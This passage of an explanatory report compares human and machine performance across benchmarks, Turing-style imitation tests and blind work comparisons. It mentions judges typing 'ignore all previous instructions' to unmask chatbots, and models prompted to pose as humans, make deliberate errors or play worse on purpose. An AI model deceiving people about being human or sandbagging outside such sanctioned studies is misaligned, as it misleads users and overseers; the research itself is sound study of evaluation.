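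Even on the generous estimate of 10²⁰⁰ bits, the table can cover only about 670 characters of conversation, or less than a minute of talk. If that estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, an interrogator would still need only about 4,000 characters to exceed the table. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounts for the time the machine needs to fetch a reply, since data stored billions of light years away would arrive too late to use in a conversation. This reduces the longest test the machine could pass from 37 seconds to 27, and the surface-area limit reduces it to 18. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre could pass a test of at most 5.6 seconds.

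### What the reply leaves open

Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument. He says that he hasn't shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, and that another objection might succeed.

One gap is that a machine could cheat without storing everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ruling out a giant table doesn't rule out every other kind of mere simulation. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The hybrid wouldn't have to be perfect, because people in a long test also misread sentences, get bored and wander off the subject.

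No calculation like Shieber's shows that the hybrid is impossible. It's also unclear where to draw the line between a trick and a real ability. A program that stores a million sums is cheating at arithmetic, but one that stores the rule for addition can do arithmetic, at least in the sense that matters for a test. A tester can tell them apart without looking inside them by setting sums that nobody has set before.

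The other, more practical gap is that Shieber's reply protects a test whose questions are unrestricted, random and secret, and a published benchmark's questions are none of these. A table of 10³⁰¹ exchanges is impossible, but the short answers to 2,500 exam questions would take up less than two megabytes.

### Expert exams, easy puzzles and tests without people

Testers have chosen three kinds of tasks: questions few experts can answer, puzzles most people can solve, and mathematical tasks defined without reference to people. The scores below are percentages, except for SuperARC scores, which range from 0 to 1.

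| Task set | Human result | Early machine score | Later machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | No baseline for the whole exam | Below 10 (January 2025) | 37.5 (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | None for this tier | About 5 (July 2025) | 97.6 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64 on average, on the public evaluation puzzles | 0 (GPT-3, 2020) | 97.5 (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
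| ARC-AGI-2 | 60 on average | Below 5 (March 2025) | 84.6 (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| SuperARC | None in the ranking | 0.042 (ChatGPT-4.5) | 0.000 (ChatGPT-5.2) |

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* from 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, each question with a short answer that is easy to check. Nearly a thousand experts contributed. The organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which partly explains the low early scores. This selection may also explain some of the later rise, since a model that failed a question through bad luck will sometimes get it right on the next attempt.

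A high score would show expert knowledge of closed questions with known answers, but Phan and colleagues say it wouldn't by itself show that a machine can do research. The human level is also hard to determine. A machine that scores 40% probably beats any single person on the whole exam, because nobody knows a hundred subjects, but specialists may still beat it in their own fields.

Mathematicians wrote original problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, with answers a program can check. The best models solved less than 2% of the problems when Glazer, Erdil and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* (2024). In 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems.

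In 2025 Epoch tested people on some of the easier tiers, giving eight teams of mathematicians and other experts four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%, more than the average team but less than all the teams combined. The time limit matters because a specialist might normally spend days on such problems.

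*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. This is strong evidence that the model can solve very difficult problems with definite answers, but it doesn't show that the model would choose interesting problems or explain a proof well. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. This doesn't mean OpenAI trained on them, but the problems in a private test should be kept from the company whose model takes it.

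The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that need little knowledge, unlike a typical hard exam. François Chollet introduced the first test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers shouldn't help much.

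LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) measured the 64% human average on ARC-AGI-1 in *H-ARC*, and nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. The average person therefore fails many puzzles that other people can solve. Machines now score well above the human average on both tests, though the ARC-AGI-1 machine scores come from a different set of puzzles than the human average.

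Puzzles of this kind are most informative while machines fail them. When GPT-3 scored zero on puzzles that people find manageable, it clearly lacked something people have. A score of 97.5% shows this gap has closed. It's good evidence that a machine can infer a simple new rule from a few examples, but not that it can do anything harder. ARC Prize has since moved on to interactive games with ARC-AGI-3.

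### SuperARC and the missing humans

In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) try to avoid human questions and answers altogether. They start from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a thousand repetitions of "01", but a record of a thousand coin flips usually has no program much shorter than the record itself. A system that finds a short program for a sequence has found its pattern and can predict how it continues.

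In the main test, models receive 100 short binary sequences and have to find a formula that reproduces each one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues sort the correct answers into three types. A "print" answer just repeats the sequence, an "ordinal" answer lists the positions of the ones, and any other correct formula counts as a real attempt at the pattern. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

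Here ρ₁ is the share of answers with a real formula, ρ₂ the share of ordinal answers and ρ₃ the share of print answers. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the formulas compress the sequences.

ChatGPT-4.5 reproduced every sequence correctly, but only by listing positions. With δ₂ = 0.419, it scored 0.419/10, or 0.042, the highest score of any language model. Claude 3.5 got 80% of the sequences wrong but found real formulas for 6%, and scored nearly as high, at 0.033. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got every sequence wrong and scored zero.

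Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models can get worse at fundamental reasoning while they improve on tests designed around people. But the newer models' zeros are weak evidence that they are worse at finding patterns than ChatGPT-4o-Mini, which earned about 0.008 by repeating each sequence without looking for a pattern. The newer models can surely copy a short string too. Perhaps they tried to find a real pattern and failed, or perhaps the prompt misled them.

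The penalty for printing the sequence is also debatable. It's fair if the sequence has a shorter description, but fewer than one in 500 binary strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so printing a random string is usually close to the best possible answer.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' own method scores a perfect 1.000 in the ranking by design. King's College London announced the first results in *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), reporting that leading models are "still far from AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The release identifies the senior author, Hector Zenil, as the founder of a company that applies "superintelligence to healthcare". Researchers with no stake in the method should repeat the test, though none of this makes it wrong.

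The ranking doesn't include people, which is the larger problem for comparing them with machines. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say people could solve the tasks in principle, but don't necessarily expect them to do well. If typical adults also scored near zero, the test would show how far both adults and machines are from an ideal, but not which is better. A high score would show skill at compressing and predicting sequences, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that a system could have that skill and still lack common sense and social intelligence.

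### Leaked questions and wrong answers

Familiar questions can raise a score even when nobody has leaked the answers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested models on sequences of ordinary integers as well as binary ones, and the models did much better on the integers. The researchers think the models recognised well-known sequences and recalled the formulas. This is a good reason to include unfamiliar tasks, though the integer sequences may also have been easier in other ways.

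Contamination is the more direct problem, in which the test questions or answers are in the training data. Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked and the machine gets all of those right. If it would solve a share a of the questions without help, its score is

s = c + (1 − c)a

If 30% of the questions have leaked, a machine that would otherwise answer 50% correctly scores 65%, assuming it gets every leaked question right. It then appears to beat people who score 55% by ten points, although without the leak it would score five points below them.

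SWE-bench Verified is a respected benchmark of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model has to write a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. Because the projects are public, the original fixes are public too. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The Decoder described the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

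OpenAI also examined 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because of how the problems were chosen, that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark of 500. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

The two faults make each other worse. If a test checks for a detail that the problem description never mentions, a good programmer may write a working fix and fail, while a model that can reproduce the original fix from its training data passes. Scores then reflect memorization more than skill on the problems that separate the top models. OpenAI concluded that scores on the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

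FrontierMath had a similar problem with its answers, even though experts wrote the questions and Epoch didn't publish most of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50, so the early and later scores in the table come from slightly different sets.

Wrong answers in a test's key matter little when scores are low but a great deal when scores are near the top. If a machine scores 5% and two fifths of the answers in the key are wrong, its score on the questions whose listed answers are right is still only about 8%. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a perfect solver would score 90%, and a machine that scored 97% would have to be reproducing some of the mistakes. Anyone who claims that a machine beats the best experts by a few points therefore has to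 show that the key's error rate is smaller than the gap.

A machine can also get the answers while the test is running. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant against both because he copies each one's moves to the other board. A model with internet access can do something similar if the answer key, or a person willing to help, is online.

### A checklist for benchmark claims

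A benchmark score is reasonable evidence that machines respond better than people if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Did the tester name the range of tasks in advance and sample from it, instead of collecting questions that models fail?
- Are some of the tasks new in kind, and written after the system's training ended?
- Were the questions secret from everyone who built the system, including any company that paid for the benchmark?
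- Did a stated group of people do the same tasks under comparable conditions?
- Has someone independent checked the answer key, especially for questions that strong solvers get "wrong"?
- Did the tester control what the system could look up during the test?
- Is the machine's lead larger than both the sampling error and the likely error in the key?
- Does the claim stay within the range of tasks that the tester sampled?

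## Tests of whether a machine can pass for a human

In an imitation test, a judge chats with a hidden respondent about anything, then decides whether it was a person or a machine. This avoids several of the problems with benchmarks, because there is no fixed list of questions that could leak and no answer key that could contain mistakes. But the judge is rating how human the answers seem, and a better answer may seem less human.

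### How the test works

*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The judge sat in a room with two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model. The person's role was to help the judge, and the model's role was to mislead the judge. After practising on a dummy chatbot that asked things like "What is your favorite rugby team?", the judge questioned both respondents with no time limit. The judge then labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN".

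The organisers had to make many choices that Turing left open. They excluded groups of participants who knew each other, since a friend is easy to recognise. They also kept out computer science and philosophy students, because Turing said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines.

Turing set no time limit. Many organisers use five minutes because he predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the criterion for passing. The University of Reading nevertheless used it in 2014 to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd English and gaps in its knowledge. The 70% figure is also lenient, because a judge who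 guesses is right half the time, and a machine could pass even if judges identified it in up to 70% of games.

The Canterbury test had three parties: a judge, a person and a machine. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single respondent and says whether it is human. Turing saw a problem with this version, because judges could avoid being fooled by calling every respondent a machine, including the people.

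Judges can also mistake people for machines. In a two-party test from 2024, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but they took real people for humans 67% of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The largest two-party test had more than 1.5 million players, who chatted for two minutes per game. They guessed correctly in 68% of all games and 60% of games against a bot.

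In a three-party test, a judge who picks the machine as the human also rejects a person. Judges who pick the machine half the time do no better than guessing. The test should be harder for the machine because the judge can compare the two sets of answers directly and knows that exactly one respondent is human.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor rules

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They published the terms as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), and their test is much more demanding than a five-minute chat.

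A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat and together choose the third member. The committee appoints three judges and three human participants whom the judges don't know, personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the three people and the computer by text message for two hours each, which adds up to eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A full session has at least three trials. Everyone interviewed may invent a life story. The human participants must not have had their intelligence enhanced by machines or genetic engineering, because using people who are partly machine would make the test easier for the computer.

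At the end, each judge says whether each of the four candidates is human or a machine, and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say it is human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the three people.

Here is an invented trial in which the computer meets the first condition and fails the second.

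| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Human, 2 | Human, 2 | Machine, 1 | 2 |
| Ana | Human, 4 | Human, 3 | Human, 4 | 4 |
| Ben | Human, 3 | Human, 4 | Human, 2 | 3 |
| Carla | Machine, 1 | Machine, 1 | Human, 3 | 1 |

Judges 1 and 2 mistake Carla for the machine and say the computer is human, which is enough for the first condition. But the computer's median rank of 2 is higher only than Carla's 1, and it also needed to match Ben's or Ana's. The ranking keeps the computer from winning just because one participant happened to seem unusually mechanical.

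The second condition is usually the harder one. Suppose the judges can't tell the candidates apart at all, so they rank them at random and name whoever they put last as the machine. Each judge then has a one in four chance of naming the computer, and the computer meets the first condition with probability

(3/4)³ + 3 × (1/4) × (3/4)² = 27/32, or about 84%

Counting the possible rankings gives a probability of 9/16, or about 56%, of meeting the second condition. With judges of this kind, a computer that meets the second condition always meets the first, so even a perfect imitator would fail about 44% of individual trials.

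The general rules don't specify how many trials the computer has to pass, and the number matters. A perfect imitator would win about 92% of the time if it had to pass one trial out of three, but only about 18% of the time if it had to pass all three. The committee can write more detailed rules, and it would be wise to set the number before anyone has seen a result.

### Models that seem more human than people

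The best-known evidence that machines can pass comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human respondent. The judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. A typical round had only eight messages.

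Some models received a short prompt telling them to convince the judge they were human, along with practical information about the game. Others also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier exploratory study.

The win rate is the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with a fixed length of 15 minutes, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

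| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26 | 47 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | Not tested |
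| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitates a psychiatrist, to check that the judges were paying attention. The judges usually spotted it, so they were. Some of those it fooled thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic. On Prolific, judges identified ELIZA correctly 73% of the time, three percentage points too often for it to pass under the 70% rule.

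Jones and Bergen say a machine passes if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%. This is a weak criterion when there are few games, because a real difference can easily go unnoticed. Llama passed with 45% among the undergraduates, for example, but that result is also compatible with judges doing somewhat better than chance. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much stronger, because judges across both groups picked it over the real person in 73% of games, far too often to be luck.

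Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that it was distinguishable from people, because judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Anyone who knew about this bias could reverse every verdict and identify the machine in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person might win most games against another. They suggest that the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

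Without the persona, GPT-4.5's overall win rate fell from 73% to 36%. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the model's pass, because every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. But the drop does show that someone had to work out for the model what would seem human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

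### The man–woman version

Turing first described a game in which a man pretends to be a woman and a judge has to tell him from a real woman. He then asked whether the judge would be wrong "as often" when a machine takes the man's place. On one reading, the machine passes if it fools the judge at least as often as the man does.

Temtsin and colleagues scored GPT-4-Turbo this way, with 37 games of each kind. Judges identified the man in 16 games (43%) and the computer in 36 (97%), so the model clearly failed. Games with the man averaged 24 minutes and games with the computer averaged 14, which also suggests that the man was harder to identify. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes.

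Temtsin and colleagues' data give little support to their claim that machines passed earlier tests because of the five-minute limit. The length of a game didn't predict whether the judge was right, and extending games to 15 minutes didn't help Jones and Bergen's judges much. The model and its prompt probably better explain why the two studies' results differ. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than Jones and Bergen's GPT-4.5, and told it to write formal language in at most two sentences with frequent grammatical errors, which is an unusual way for a student to chat. Jones and Bergen's judges also usually spotted GPT-4o when it had no persona, so the two studies may not disagree much.

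If judges identify the man only 43% of the time, a machine needs a win rate of at least 57% to do as well. GPT-4.5 with its persona would be well above that, GPT-5 slightly above it and Llama, at 56%, slightly below. The comparison is rough, since the participants were different and the 43% comes from only 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant difference between the man's result and chance, and suggest that testers can use 50% instead of measuring the man's result.

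### Longer games, another language and speech

Almost all of these results come from chats in English. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026, having predicted that it would fail. They reasoned that models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and that the Finnish used in public writing differs a lot from spoken Finnish.

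Thirty-six participants each judged one game. The judge typed a question, saw a person's answer and the model's answer at the same time, and said which was human. The researchers gave the model the description of the experiment that participants received and let it write its own prompt, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the person's. This partly answers the worry that the model passes only because a researcher has told it how to behave.

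At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, so the model passed by the criterion Segersven and Henttonen had set. But with only 33 clear verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, so a test with more judges might have shown that they could detect the model.

The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, much closer in length to those under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, but the average judge asked only about five questions while also answering someone else's. Conversations in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games had a median of 22 messages. Reporting the number of exchanges along with the minutes would be more informative.

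The judges often looked for the wrong things. Those who went by style, such as slang or a missing comma, were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they asked about memories and feelings. Probing the known limits of language models may also have helped, but that result is borderline. Jones and Bergen's most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the respondent to "ignore all previous instructions", while questions about human experiences worked badly. A tester therefore has to decide whether to allow such tricks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that Turing's test excludes trick questions of the kind computer scientists use to unmask chatbots.

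Judges with special knowledge may be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen found no link between judges' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models, but the study didn't specifically recruit experts. They recommend recruiting experts, running tests of an hour or more, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback.

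Machines have done worse in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test in which human judges correctly classified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine, and 73% of all dialogues. Nine AI models that judged the same material averaged only 45% accuracy, and the best reached 63%. So we can't yet make these tests cheaper by replacing human judges with machines, at least not with the models in that study.

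### The Process Turing Test

A judge could observe more than typed answers. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Process Turing Test, which looks at how a respondent works through a task.

CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots, are a simple example. The AI agents in the study selected the right tiles about as well as people did, so they could not be identified by their scores. But they clicked the tiles in a different order and moved between rows and columns differently.

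Rmus and colleagues used 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology. Ninety-seven people did them, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did the whole set 50 times. In one task, the player repeatedly chooses among four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. The performance measure is the player's result. The process measures include how often the player stays with a deck after winning or switches after losing, and how much they explore early on.

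On 13 of the 30 tasks, the scores of people and agents didn't differ significantly. For each task, the researchers trained a program to tell people from agents using only the process measures. On those 13 tasks, these programs reached a mean AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.55 using only the scores.

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen person a higher "human" score than a randomly chosen machine. If it gives two people 0.9 and 0.5 and two machines 0.7 and 0.2, the person scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1, when every person scores higher than every machine. An AUC of 0.88 is high, but it doesn't mean that the program labels 88% of respondents correctly.

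Machines can learn to imitate the process too. On three of the tasks, a program of this kind classified the ordinary agents as human in at most 20% of sessions, but it classified Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million human decisions, as human in 44%. When Rmus and colleagues trained models directly to match the process measures, the average share of sessions classified as human rose to 66%, and the largest model reached 90.5%. On tasks the models hadn't trained on, the average fell to 20%. Testers who use this method should therefore keep changing the tasks and keep the measures secret.

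All 97 human participants came from one pool, so "human" here means similar to those participants. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that presumably has an interest in showing that such methods work, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The test also doesn't show that the agents' way of working is worse. An agent that clicks on CAPTCHA tiles in an unusual order still solves the puzzle.

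### Why passing does not show superiority

GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it received the persona prompt to use slang and act like an introvert, although its knowledge presumably stayed the same. This suggests that win rates don't measure how good the answers are.

Speed and knowledge can count against a machine. Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. More recently, Jones and Bergen delayed the models' messages so that the replies wouldn't come too quickly, and Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to pause before answering, as if it were thinking and typing.

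A correct answer to a hard question can reveal that a respondent is a machine. If 5% of people and every machine can answer a question, then five of 100 people and all of 100 machines will get it right. A correct answer therefore comes from a machine in 100 of 105 cases, or about 95%, so the machine does better to say it doesn't know. Jones and Bergen found that judges who picked a respondent as human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were among the most accurate. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk.

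A win rate above 50% shows that judges found the machine more humanlike than the people it was compared with, which doesn't mean that it gave better answers. GPT-4.5 beat people by this measure, but a patient or a client usually wants the more accurate or more useful answer. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and isn't a direct test of intelligence.

Turing's defenders can accept most of this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that he considered success in the game sufficient for thinking, but not necessary for it or a definition of it. "I don't want to give a definition of thinking," he said in 1952. A brilliant machine that fails because it answers too quickly is therefore not a counterexample to his claim.

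This defends the test as evidence of thinking, but not as evidence that a machine is better than people. Passing an imitation test can support, at most, the claim that a machine matches the people it imitates in whatever the judges examined. Testers can raise the standard by choosing more skilled people. In 1948 Turing described a version in which the judge plays chess against a hidden person and a hidden program. The hidden person could be a grandmaster. But today's best chess programs play better than any grandmaster, so they would have to play worse on purpose to pass. They would have no reason to do so if judges simply picked the better move.

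## Blind comparisons of human and machine answers

In a comparison test, judges pick the better response without being told which one came from the machine. This is the most direct way to test whether a machine's response is better. It works even when there is no answer key, as with a legal memo or an advertisement, but the result then depends entirely on the judges.

### Two proposed tests

*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, describes an exam for one machine and three graduate students from physics, mathematics and computer science departments at leading research universities. For two hours, three expert interviewers ask all four candidates the same questions, chosen to favour the students. The candidates may use the internet but may not consult other people. A disinterested third party then grades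 the answers without knowing who gave them. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the three students.

Most people would do badly in this exam. But each student also has to answer questions from the other two subjects, which helps a machine that can handle all three. The outdated rule on outside help bars other people but not other machines, so a student could now put every question to a public chatbot. Unless the organisers ban this, the exam could compare one machine with another.

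In February 2024, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher who worked on AlphaGo, proposed a simpler rule, the "Strong Turing Test", based on the machine's win rate against people. A machine that wins 50% of the comparisons counts as AGI, and one that wins 95% against any set of humans counts as a superintelligence.

"Any set of humans" includes the best specialists in every field, so the tester would have to recruit them as opponents.

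### What a win rate shows

Suppose a machine is exactly as good as the students in the Metaculus exam. It is then equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, and it passes if it comes first or second, so its chance is one half. If its developer may enter it five times and needs only one pass, the chance rises to

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32, or about 97%

Even a weaker machine has a fair chance. Let q be the share of such students that the machine would outscore. If the only luck is in which students turn up, it beats at least two of the three with probability

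3q² − 2q³

A machine that outscores only 30% of the students has a 22% chance of passing on one attempt and a 70% chance of passing at least once in five. The organisers could fix this by holding ten sessions, with new students each time, and requiring at least eight passes. A machine equal to the typical student would then succeed about 5% of the time, and one that outscores 80% of the students would succeed about 92% of the time.

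Many separate comparisons give a more precise result than one exam, but even 100 leave considerable uncertainty. If a machine wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval, which is the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 50% to 69%. The machine could be barely better than the people or beat them two times out of three. Near 50%, the margin of error for n comparisons is roughly 1/√n, which is ten percentage points for 100 comparisons and three for 1,000.

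Showing that a machine is better than people requires a confidence interval for its win rate that lies entirely above 50%, while showing that it is about equal requires a narrow interval around 50%. A machine that wins 50 out of 100 comparisons has an interval of about 40% to 60%, so it could easily be worse or better than the people. Showing that its true win rate is within five points of 50% takes at least 385 comparisons, even if it wins exactly half of them.

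The Strong Turing Test's threshold for AGI is ambiguous unless the tester states the number of comparisons. A machine slightly worse than people will often reach 50% by luck in a small test, and one exactly as good will often fall just short.

A machine can have a "win or tie" figure above 50% without being ahead of people. If it wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40, it is level with them, and counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 50%. Some testers instead report the share of wins and ties together, which would be 60%.

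### GDPval: office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of test to professional work. The OpenAI researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within them, chose 44 occupations that pay the most in total wages and involve mostly digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

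For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Because comparisons on the same task tend to have similar results, the overall result is less precise than it would be with 1,980 separate tasks.

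Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. The experts preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4%. It is somewhat reassuring that a competitor's model came first in OpenAI's own test.

By February 2026 the best score had risen to 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%, a win rate of 67% if ties count as half. That is well above 50%, even with a margin of error of about seven points for 220 separate tasks. This is good evidence that these judges preferred the model's work to the professionals' on these tasks.

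The tasks leave out a lot of what professionals do. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models everything they needed in the request, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants. When the researchers removed some of the context, the models did worse. The tasks also excluded work that requires confidential personal data, specialised software or talking to colleagues.

### The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects

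*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), developed by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains 240 projects, each with the original instructions, the input files and the finished human product. The researchers paid freelancers an average of $41 for samples of past work and added some projects from other sources. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. A typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, but a few very long ones bring the average to 29.

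Three evaluators compare the machine's work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority vote whether the machine's work fulfils the instructions at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. The evaluators know which work is the human's, so the comparison is not blind.

The best system, an AI agent called Manus, scored 2.5% in the first round. Many failures were objective defects rather than matters of taste. Nearly 18% of the machines' submissions contained corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

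The rate has risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. A later ranking from Scale Labs, which includes models released up to late September 2026, has Opus 5.5 first at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra second at 20.83%, or 51 and 50 accepted projects out of 240. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is about 17% to 27%.

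Better software and longer time limits explain some of the rise. Evaluators still reject the best model's work on nearly four out of five projects.

The evaluators in the first round agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is likely when nearly every submission fails. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of the submissions at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Evaluators agreed only 56.9% of the time on the harder task of comparing two machines' work, where they could also call a tie. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall too as the machines improve.

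### Why the two tests give such different pictures

In February 2026, the GDPval results taken alone suggested that machines had overtaken professionals, while the Remote Labor Index results taken alone suggested that machines could hardly do professional work at all.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
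| Where the tasks come from | Experts wrote them for the test | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Average human working time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge's question | Which is better? | Would a client accept this as at least as good? |
| Do judges know which is human? | No, but they may guess | Yes |
| First best score (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Both scores combine wins and ties, so the counting method can't explain the gap. Project length doesn't seem to be the main reason either, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Brand and Burnham had earlier thought that longer tasks and weak multimedia skills both contributed to the low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

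The kind of product probably matters most. Language models are much better at text than at video or 3D design. Their early successes on the Remote Labor Index included reports, code for interactive charts, logos and simple audio editing.

The human standard also differs. A GDPval judge may prefer the machine's report even if both reports are mediocre. On the Remote Labor Index, the machine has to match a finished product that the researchers had already checked. Freelancers presumably also offered some of their better work when asked for samples.

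Evaluators who know which work a machine produced could judge it more strictly. That might affect close cases, but it can't explain empty files and missing scenes.

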